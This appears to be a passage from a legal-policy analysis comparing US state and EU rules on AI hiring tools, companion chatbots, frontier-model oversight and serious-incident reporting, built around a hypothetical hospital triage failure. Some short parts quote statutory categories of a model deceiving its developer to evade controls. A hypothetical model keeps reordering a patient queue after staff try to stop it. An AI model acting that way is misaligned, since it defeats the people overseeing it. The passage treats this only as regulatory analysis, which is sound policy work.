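Illinois has both kinds of duty, but in separate laws. Its Human Rights Act, as amended from January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI in recruitment or hiring if this has a discriminatory effect. An applicant does not have to show intent to discriminate. Employers also may not use postcodes as a proxy for characteristics such as race, and they must give notice that they use AI. The statute requires notice to an "employee", so it is somewhat unclear whether applicants must also be notified, although the statute expressly covers recruitment.

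These duties fall on the employer in all three arrangements. The amendment does not require the integrator to test the tool, or the model's maker to document its data. An employer that discovers a problem has to rely on its contract with the integrator, and the integrator has to rely on its own contract with the model's maker.

An auditor who reviews a large frontier developer under SB 315 in 2028 will check whether the developer complied with the law, including by following its own catastrophic-risk framework. The audit will not cover whether the model's rankings disadvantage older job applicants, even if thousands of Illinois employers use the model.

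California divides its rules on hiring between two regulators. Regulations from the state's Civil Rights Council, in force since October 2025, apply employment discrimination law to automated decision systems. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years, and a court can consider whether and how well they tested for bias. The regulations can treat a company that screens applicants for an employer as the employer's agent, so an integrator that operates the tool may be directly liable. The maker of a general model is much less likely to be directly liable, because it doesn't carry out the employer's recruitment.

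The state's privacy regulator has separate rules for businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions. Businesses already doing so must comply by 1 January 2027. They must give notice before using the technology, and people have rights to information and, in some cases, to opt out. The rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. An employer is therefore outside them if its recruiter properly considers every application, but will find it harder to argue this if the recruiter never opens the bottom 180.

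Unlike Colorado's law, the privacy rules also require a business that supplies such technology to another business for significant decisions to give the recipient any facts it has that are needed for a risk assessment. This helps the employer most when it deals directly with the tool's maker. The maker of a general model can again argue that it supplied a model for many purposes, not a technology for making hiring decisions.

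| Who has duties over the ranking? | Colorado | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One company makes the model and the tool | The company and the employer | The employer | The employer, and the company if it acts as the employer's agent |
| 2. The tool calls another company's model | The integrator and the employer; usually not the model's maker | The employer | The employer, and possibly the integrator |
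| 3. The tool uses a fine-tuned open-weight model | The integrator and the employer; usually not the publisher | The employer | The employer, and possibly the integrator |

The table leaves out California's privacy rules, which also bind some suppliers. No statute in any of these states connects the two kinds of duty. The frontier-model laws of all three states provide that their duties apply in addition to those under other laws, so a developer can't use its safety framework as an excuse for breaking discrimination law. But these provisions don't specify what the developer should pass on to an integrator or which regulator should investigate a fault that began in the model. Colorado has a more basic problem because it has no frontier-model law and its attorney general cannot enforce California's.

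A modest amendment would fix much of this. Colorado could require the maker of any model inside a covered tool to answer reasonable questions about known limitations and training data, once the integrator tells it about the use. The maker would not have to monitor all its customers, and it could still refuse to sell to recruitment firms. The requirement would work less well for open-weight models, whose publishers might receive thousands of questions, but they could answer most of these in a public document.

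### A chatbot under two California laws

One company can also have both kinds of duty. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) counts more than a dozen AI laws that the state enacted that year, including SB 53 and the companion-chatbot law SB 243. Since January 2026, SB 243 has applied to chatbots that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations.

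Suppose a large frontier developer offers a chatbot that remembers past conversations and markets it as an assistant for study and work, but a lonely 16-year-old talks to it every night for three months. SB 243 excludes bots that people use only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. A general chatbot does much more than that, so it may well be a companion chatbot despite its marketing. The definition depends partly on what the system can do, similar to the EU's ban on generators that can undress people, but not on compute.

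| | SB 53 | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm the law addresses | Catastrophes | Self-harm, and harm to children |
| What the company publishes | A safety framework and reports on its models | Its protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm |
| What it must do for users | Nothing directly | Tell them they are talking to AI where they might think otherwise, and refer people at risk to crisis services |
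| Extra duties for known minors | None | Remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps to prevent sexually explicit images |
| Regular reports | Risks from internal use, to the Office of Emergency Services | Crisis referrals, to the Office of Suicide Prevention, from July 2027 |
| Who can sue | The attorney general | People whom a violation has injured |

The two laws' duties complement each other here, with very little duplication. The company can use some of the same staff and monitoring software for both, and could publish the documents on one page. But it could follow its SB 53 framework fully and still have no plan for the 16-year-old, because SB 53 does not count harm to one person as a catastrophic risk.

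The penalties also differ. SB 243 lets an injured user recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If 5,000 users each proved one violation, the company would owe at least $5 million, five times the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53.

If another firm built a companion chatbot on the same model and offered it under its own name, that firm would have the duties under SB 243. The model's maker would keep its duties under SB 53, but neither law would require the maker to help the firm find out why the model had encouraged a user's despair.

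### The case for regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that both triggers are the wrong starting point for the most serious risks. They would instead regulate the companies that develop the most advanced AI. The trigger could be a company's annual spending on AI research and development, for example $1 billion.

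They argue that compute thresholds are a poor basis for regulation because training methods change quickly, which makes the size of one training run an increasingly poor guide for regulators. They also argue that rules on uses burden many ordinary businesses and still miss risks that arise before anyone uses a product. A company's security, its internal use of models and its managers' response to warnings affect every model it has. Financial regulators similarly supervise a bank as a whole as well as its individual products.

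The break-ins of July 2026 support this argument. Under the EU act, the companies' duties may depend on whether each model was on the market and which training run it came from. A rule that applied to the whole company would have covered both released and research models, and the regulator could have asked directly how the company isolated its tests.

The state laws have adopted part of the idea. They use a model's compute to decide which companies to cover and revenue to decide which of those have heavier duties. Many of those duties concern how the company manages itself. But revenue is a worse measure than spending for assigning the heavier duties, as the following four invented companies show.

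| Company | Largest model it trains | Annual revenue | AI research spending | Status under SB 53 | Over $1 billion in spending? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established AI company | 5 × 10^26 | $10 billion | $8 billion | Large frontier developer | Yes |
| Laboratory funded by investors | 3 × 10^26 | $10 million | $2 billion | Frontier developer | Yes |
| Retailer that fine-tunes an open model | 10^22 (added) | $50 billion | $50 million | Not covered | No |
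| Start-up that distils a stronger model | 10^24 | $5 million | $20 million | Not covered | No |

A spending test would bring the laboratory under the full rules, which seems right, but it would not cover the start-up. This is the most serious objection to regulating only large companies. Distillation and open-weight models let firms that spend very little obtain strong capabilities. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need more legislation. Ball and Ramakrishnan can reply that the newest dangers will usually appear first at the companies that spend the most. They are probably right, but this is less reassuring when cheap models catch up within months.

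Companies could also manipulate a spending test by moving research to a partner or classifying it as something else. Counting affiliates' spending together, as the state laws do with revenue, helps with subsidiaries but not independent contractors. A company might also spend $1 billion on AI for warehouse robots without developing models near the frontier, so the test probably needs a second condition on the kind of AI.

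Company-level regulation also does very little about the recruitment tool, since the integrator may have 30 employees and the employer may spend nothing on AI research. A regulator could know everything about the model maker's security and still not know whether the tool's rankings are fair. The argument for company-level regulation is persuasive as a reason to replace compute thresholds, or at least to supplement them, but rules on hiring are still needed.

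### Federal pressure on the state laws

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and the Commerce Department to identify especially burdensome ones. States with laws identified as burdensome could lose some federal broadband funding. The order singled out Colorado's 2024 act, on the grounds that a ban on algorithmic discrimination might make models give false answers. It also called for a federal law to override conflicting state laws, with an exception for child safety laws. That exception might protect parts of SB 243. The order cannot itself invalidate a state law, which would take a court or Congress.

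xAI did go to court over Colorado's act. As Scace reports, a federal court issued a temporary order on 27 April 2026 that blocked enforcement while the case continued. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* adds that the attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed he would not enforce the old act that summer. The governor signed the replacement 17 days after the court's order.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that xAI's pending challenge could still delay the replacement statute's start date. But xAI sued over the original act, whose main duties no longer exist. An argument against a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination does not automatically apply to a duty to tell an applicant that an employer used a ranking tool.

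Congress has come closer to acting on the frontier-model laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* explains that large developers would instead have to address and disclose catastrophic risks under federal law. The draft would also require twice-yearly audits of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

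House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group also objected that the draft would do too little about the dangers of advanced AI. But the draft is stricter on audits than any of the three state laws, since only Illinois requires audits, and only once a year.

The phrase "targeting the development of AI models" seems to cover SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Colorado's requirement to notify applicants concerns use, so it would probably remain in force. Colorado's requirement that a tool's developer describe its training data is harder to classify. If a court treated this requirement as a law on development, employers would still have duties to applicants but would lose their main legal source of information about the tool.

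A Senate draft went further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a proposal to give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. The talks had stalled by 29 September, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported doubts that senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. Neither draft had become law by early December.

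The three frontier-model laws already allow for some federal rules. Each lets a state agency designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that a developer can follow in place of certain state requirements:

| State | What federal compliance can replace | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| California | Incident reporting | The federal standard is at least substantially equivalent |
| New York | Incident reporting | The same, and the developer sends the state copies of its federal reports |
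| Illinois | The whole act | Federal rules on incidents, catastrophic risk and independent audits are all at least substantially equivalent |

According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the Illinois process determines when complying with federal requirements satisfies the corresponding state duties. Illinois concedes the most to federal law but sets the strictest conditions, so a federal reporting rule that doesn't require audits would not qualify.

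Under these clauses, a developer that declares it will follow a designated federal document violates the state's act if it then fails to do so. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become enforceable in California, New York or Illinois. This is a sensible way to avoid duplicate reports while keeping state enforcement, but it depends on the federal government writing suitable standards and on Congress leaving the state laws in place.

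California's SB 53 has one further exception, which needs no action by Congress. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. For example, a federal agency that bought access to a model could in principle require secrecy that prevented the developer from publishing a risk summary. The developer would still have its other duties under SB 53.

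Colorado's act has no general clause of this kind. It accepts some notices that lenders already give under federal credit law, and it has special provisions for insurers, schools and health-care providers. It has no similar provisions for employers. A hospital that is exempt for decisions about patients must still follow the act when it uses a tool to rank applicants for a nursing job.

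## One failure reported under several laws

Several of these laws require a company to report serious failures to a regulator. They differ on what counts as serious, who must report it and how quickly, so one flaw can lead to several reports or to none. This section uses a hospital as its example because hiring tools rarely cause sudden physical harm.

### A hypothetical death

A hypothetical AI company has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and earns $10 billion a year. Its model counts as posing systemic risk under EU law, and the company is a large frontier developer in California, New York and Illinois. An integrator uses the model, over the internet, in a system that sorts emergency patients by urgency, which is a listed high-risk use in the EU. The model has a flaw that makes it underrate chest pain in translated patient descriptions. At a hospital in Portugal, the system sends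 several patients with translated descriptions of chest pain to the back of the queue, and one dies.

The hospital, the integrator and the AI company find out at different times:

- **Day 0:** The patient dies. Staff think the illness progressed unusually fast.
- **Day 5:** A hospital review finds that the system had rated the patient as low-risk.
- **Day 6:** The hospital tells the integrator.
- **Day 20:** The integrator has ruled out its own software and contacts the AI company.

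### What counts as a reportable incident

The EU act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The hospital death fits this definition. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives almost the same example, in which a system wrongly classifies a patient as low-risk and a doctor then misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find. The error can be one of several causes, as long as the harm would probably not have happened without it. A longer hospital stay also counts as serious harm.

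The three US laws use a much narrower term, "critical safety incident". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

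*Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a Wikipedia article copied on Kris Yotam's wiki, gives essentially the same list for New York. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that the two states define catastrophic risk identically.

The hospital death probably fits none of the four categories. Nobody stole the model, and it did not deceive anyone. A wrong urgency rating is an error rather than a loss of control, although the law does not define "loss of control". One death is also far below the catastrophic threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

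| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 26 | The hospital | The integrator first, then any importer or distributor and the national authority | Immediately, which the draft guidance reads as 24 hours |
| EU, Article 73 | The integrator | The national authority where the incident occurred | 10 days for a death, 15 for most other incidents, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
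| EU, Article 55 and the code of practice | The AI company | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 10 days for a death |
| California | Any frontier developer | The Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York | Any frontier developer | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Illinois | Large frontier developers, and possibly smaller ones | The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general | 72 hours |

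All three states shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In California, that notice goes to a suitable authority, such as the police. The triage flaw would not require this notice, even though it could kill another patient tomorrow, because it is not a critical safety incident.

The scope of Illinois's reporting duty is uncertain because the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes reporting as a duty of large developers, while Morrison Foerster describes a reporting channel for frontier developers in general. For New York, Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* clearly states that all frontier developers must report.

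South Korea and China have no close equivalent in their main AI rules. A Korean developer covered by Article 32 must monitor and respond to safety accidents and send the ministry the results of its safety work, but Article 32 does not require a separate report of each accident by a set deadline. The high-impact duties do not require anyone to report a death. China's Interim Measures require providers of public services to report illegal content they discover, but a wrong urgency rating is not illegal content, and the measures do not cover a system that only hospital staff use. Laws on medical devices or cybersecurity may require separate reports in both countries.

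### The deadlines on one timeline

The timeline below assumes that every rule is in effect and that each company takes the full time allowed to report. The US rows apply only if the incident meets the narrower definition.

| Day | What must happen by then | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | The hospital tells the integrator | No, from 2 December 2027 |
| 16 | The integrator reports to the Portuguese authority | Formally yes, but probably no effect until 2 December 2027 |
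| 23 | The Portuguese authority takes appropriate measures | As above |
| 23 | The AI company reports to New York and Illinois | New York from 1 January 2027; Illinois from 2027 or 2028 |
| 30 | The AI company sends its first report to the AI Office | Yes |
| 35 | The AI company reports to California | Yes |
| 58 | The AI company sends the AI Office an update if the incident is unresolved | Yes |
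| 60 days after resolution | The AI company sends the AI Office a final report | Yes |

The integrator almost certainly has no duty under Article 73 today. The omnibus postponed most of Chapter III, which classifies systems as high-risk and sets their requirements, but not Article 73, which is in Chapter IX and formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them do not start until 2 December 2027. The exemption for systems already on sale may keep the integrator exempt for some time after 2027.

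Davis Wright Tremaine lists incident reports among the Illinois duties that begin on 1 January 2028. Hoodline's *Illinois puts big AI on the hot seat with tough new* (2026) says the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. A developer that prepares for the earlier date will be ready in either case.

If the patient died this month, the AI company would therefore be the only one of the three required to report under these AI rules. It is furthest from the patient and the last to find out, and the AI Act does not yet require the hospital or the integrator to tell it anything.

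The time limits are also maximums. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 73*, the integrator must report a death as soon as it suspects that its system was a cause. If it suspects this on day 6, it should not delay the report until day 16 to finish its investigation, because it can send an incomplete report first.

Under the article, the ten days run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. On one reading, the integrator's time could start on day 5, when the hospital found the error. The draft guidance counts from the provider's awareness, which is fairer, since a hospital that waited two weeks could otherwise make the integrator late before the integrator knew of the error. The hospital's awareness matters when the hospital has to report in the integrator's place. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that the provider's obligations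 pass to the deployer if the provider does not answer within 24 hours.

The integrator could also have only two days to report if the failure counts as a widespread infringement. The failure might count if the integrator sold the same system to hospitals in three EU countries, the flaw harmed patients in all of them at the same time, and this broke an EU law protecting people's interests. The draft guidance includes public health among the collective interests that such an infringement can harm.

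The AI company's ten-day deadline comes from the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). The ten days start when the company learns that its model was involved, even indirectly. A company that has not signed the code must still report without undue delay, but no provision sets a number of days. Article 55 uses the term "serious incident", but the act defines it only for AI systems and leaves the code and Commission guidelines to adapt it to models.

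The guidance on Article 73 is unfinished too. The act required it by 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced only a consultation draft that September. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft after the omnibus.

### Failures that trigger no report

Small changes to the example alter who has to report. The table again assumes that every rule has started.

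| What happens | The integrator, EU | The AI company, EU | The AI company, US states |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw kills one patient | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| The flaw kills 60 patients | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| A nurse notices the wrong rating in time | No | No | No |
| The model took 9 × 10^24 operations and the Commission has not designated it | Yes | No | No |
| The model keeps reordering the queue after staff try to stop it, and a patient dies | Yes | Yes | Probably |
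| A hiring tool rejects women at thousands of employers | Yes | Yes | No |

The second row is the most surprising. Sixty deaths exceed the 50-person line, but the US laws count only certain kinds of events as catastrophic, such as a model helping with a weapon or escaping control, and a triage error is not one of them. The states wrote these laws for a different kind of disaster, and other laws deal with medical errors. As a result, a state office could receive no report under its frontier-model law even if this were the deadliest failure a model had ever caused.

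In the fifth row, by contrast, a single death from loss of control of the model is enough, because the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion apply only to catastrophic risk.

The third row shows a missed opportunity. The EU act requires a report only after harm, so the integrator can see the same wrong rating 100 times without having to report it under Article 73, as long as nurses correct it each time. The code calls for near-miss data from AI companies, but only in a report on an incident that did happen. A duty to report repeated errors that could easily have killed someone could have exposed this flaw before the death. It would also be more manageable than a duty to report every near miss, which would overwhelm the authorities.

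In the fourth row, nobody has to report the flaw as a model incident, although it may be in hundreds of other products. If the system were also outside the high-risk list, Article 73 would not apply either. Under the general EU product law that Schnurr cites, only the system's provider would then have to inform the authorities, and only if it had reason to believe that the system presented a risk.

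The hiring tool in the last row is reportable because the draft guidance gives the same example, a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender. The guidance limits such reports to large-scale, significant interference with rights, so one unfair ranking is not enough. It also excludes incidents that result from wrong and unexpected use. If an employer used the triage system to rank nurses applying for a job, the integrator probably would not have to report the results.

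### Which reports repeat each other

The three US reports are almost identical. California, New York and Illinois all require a company to give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies, describe it briefly, and state whether it involved internal use of a model. A company can write the text once and send it to all three states. In practice, a developer that operates in New York will work to that state's 72-hour limit, so California's 15-day limit will make little difference.

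The two EU reports overlap less. The integrator explains what its system did to the patient, assesses the risk and corrects the system. The AI company describes its model's involvement and, by the final report, analyses which inputs and outputs led to the death and whether any safeguards failed. The integrator's report could lead to a better warning on the hospital's screen, and the AI company's to a change in every product built on the model.

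The hospital may have a third EU report to make. Under the NIS2 Directive, the EU's cybersecurity law for essential services, an organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. If the hospital shut down the triage system and had to turn ambulances away, the cybersecurity authority would want to know when the service would return, which has little to do with why the model underrated chest pain.

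The example assumes that the triage system is not a medical device, but many real triage products probably would be. For those products, Article 73(10) limits the integrator's report under the AI Act to breaches of fundamental rights, and the integrator reports the death to the device authorities under medical device law. This avoids a duplicate report, but the AI company must still tell the AI Office about the death. The AI Office could therefore learn of a death that the integrator never reports to the national AI authority.

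The translation flaw could make the integrator's report necessary again. If the system consistently underrates patients who don't speak Portuguese, it may discriminate by ethnicity on a large scale. Both reports would be useful, because the device authority would examine whether the product is safe and the AI authority would examine whether it treats patients equally.

The clearest duplication in the EU arises when the AI company also makes the triage system, because it may then have to send two reports to the AI Office. The AI Office supervises such a system unless it is a medical device or falls under another exception. The European Parliament and Council added Article 75(1a) to the act for the systems the AI Office supervises. Under it, the provider sends its Article 73 report to the AI Office instead of the national authority, within the usual time limits.

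The company would therefore report the same death to the same office twice, once under Article 73 and once under Article 55. If it has signed the code, it would have ten days for each report. The AI Office should probably accept a single document with separate parts on the system and the model, since most of the facts are identical.

Article 75(1a) also requires the AI Office to pass the information promptly to the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is located. If the provider's legal representative is in Ireland and the patient died in Portugal, the AI Office must inform the Irish authority. The Portuguese authority should still hear from the hospital, which must inform the relevant authorities, but a duty to inform the country where the harm occurred would be more reliable.

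### Evidence, privacy and secrecy

On day 6, the integrator wants to correct the system immediately because it may hurt the next patient. But Article 73(6) requires the integrator to tell the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft guidance extends this requirement to any change that could damage that evaluation, such as a software update, a new configuration or edited logs.

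These duties are easier to reconcile than they look. The hospital can stop using the system and have nurses sort the patients. The integrator can save a copy of its software and logs, send an incomplete report that describes the planned change, and then make the change. The article requires notice, not permission, so this delays the integrator by hours rather than weeks.

The model is harder to preserve because the integrator does not control it. Article 73(6) binds the provider of the high-risk system, and the AI company could replace the model on day 12 without knowing that anyone had died. Schnurr also notes that an integrator usually cannot see the logs on its supplier's servers and has to keep only the logs under its own control. The AI Office can order companies to retain data on the systems it supervises, but this power does not cover the integrator's system because a different company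 made the model.

Privacy protections can make this worse. The hospital may have required the AI company to delete each request after seven days, a sensible precaution for health data. By day 20, the request that led to the death would be gone. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission recognises that such evidence is often lost by the time a provider hears of an incident, so it wants providers to track relevant information beforehand. A better contract would still require deletion after seven days by default, but let the hospital halt it immediately after any unexpected death. This would help only if the hospital acted within the seven days, before it knew whether the system was at fault.

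Reports can also contain personal data. Under the code, they should include the victim or affected group and, eventually, the inputs involved, which here are a dead patient's symptoms. The company may redact information that other EU law requires it to protect. The integrator could send the AI company an invented case with similar symptoms, which is enough if the error recurs. Otherwise, somebody will have to examine the original record, and the hospital will need a lawful way to share it. Signatories must also keep their documentation of the incident for at least five years, subject to EU law on that information, so they should separate the technical findings from details that identify the patient.

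Confidentiality helps companies report more openly. AI companies send their Article 55 reports through EU SEND, a secure platform described in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, though CalMatters (2025) explains that the state may share them with legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, combined incident information each year.

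That secrecy is reasonable for a description of how to attack a model, but much less so for a finding that a model underrates chest pain in translated notes. A hospital needs to know this the same day, and an anonymised annual summary would not even identify which model to stop using. Companies may also fear that a report will help someone sue them. Under the Commission's approach, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts this will hold in practice.

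### Telling the company that can fix the flaw

None of these reports necessarily reaches everyone who needs it. Schnurr finds that Article 73 requires the integrator to cooperate with the authorities but creates no equivalent duty between companies in the supply chain. The AI company has to help with an investigation only as far as Article 25(4), the rule on written agreements, covers it. That rule concerns what the AI company gives the integrator, so it does not clearly require the integrator to warn the AI company.

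The code partly fills this gap. Signatories must tell integrators and users about any direct channels for reporting incidents, and must themselves look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and databases. An AI company could therefore first learn of the death from a Portuguese newspaper. But the code's reporting commitment does not require the company to warn the other integrators that use the same model.

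The authorities may know before the AI company does. If the integrator reports on day 16, the Portuguese authority must immediately notify the Commission, which would be four days before anyone contacts the company. Article 73 does not require the Commission to pass the news on. The Portuguese authority also has to act by day 23, a week before the company's report is due, so it might restrict the triage system without knowing that the fault is in the model.

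Schnurr proposes that suppliers tell integrators about serious incidents connected to their products, including incidents in other companies' systems, and quickly distribute corrections and recall decisions. Schnurr also supports a shared database or information hub run by the industry, similar to those in aviation and cybersecurity. It would use standard report formats and protect trade secrets, security and competition. Existing AI incident databases rely largely on reports from users, who often cannot tell which model a product contains.

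An industry hub could spread warnings quickly, but a company might hesitate to show its competitors and customers evidence of a fatal flaw. A single public reporting point would be more dependable, because companies already have a legal duty to report. The Commission's broader Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 included a single entry point run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. That proposal focused on cybersecurity incidents and data breaches rather than failures like this one. In the United States, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* offers one portal for developers and the public, but only for California's law. A federal reporting standard could eventually replace the separate state reports.

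A shared form would save some typing, but it would mainly help connect cases. Suppose three hospitals in three countries each have one unexplained death, and each uses a triage system from a different integrator. Each integrator might reasonably blame its own prompt. If the form required the name and version of the underlying model, the AI Office could see that all three systems used the same one and alert the AI company and the other integrators that day.

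Such a system would have to keep the existing definitions separate, because a data breach and a fatal triage error need different experts. It could collect a few facts by the shortest applicable deadline, send them to every authority concerned, and let each request the details it needs later. A central store of health data and unfixed model flaws would attract attackers, so patient records should stay with the hospital unless an investigator needs them. The AI Office could start by adding fields for the model's name and version to the final Article 73 template and promising to tell the model's maker whenever a report names its model.
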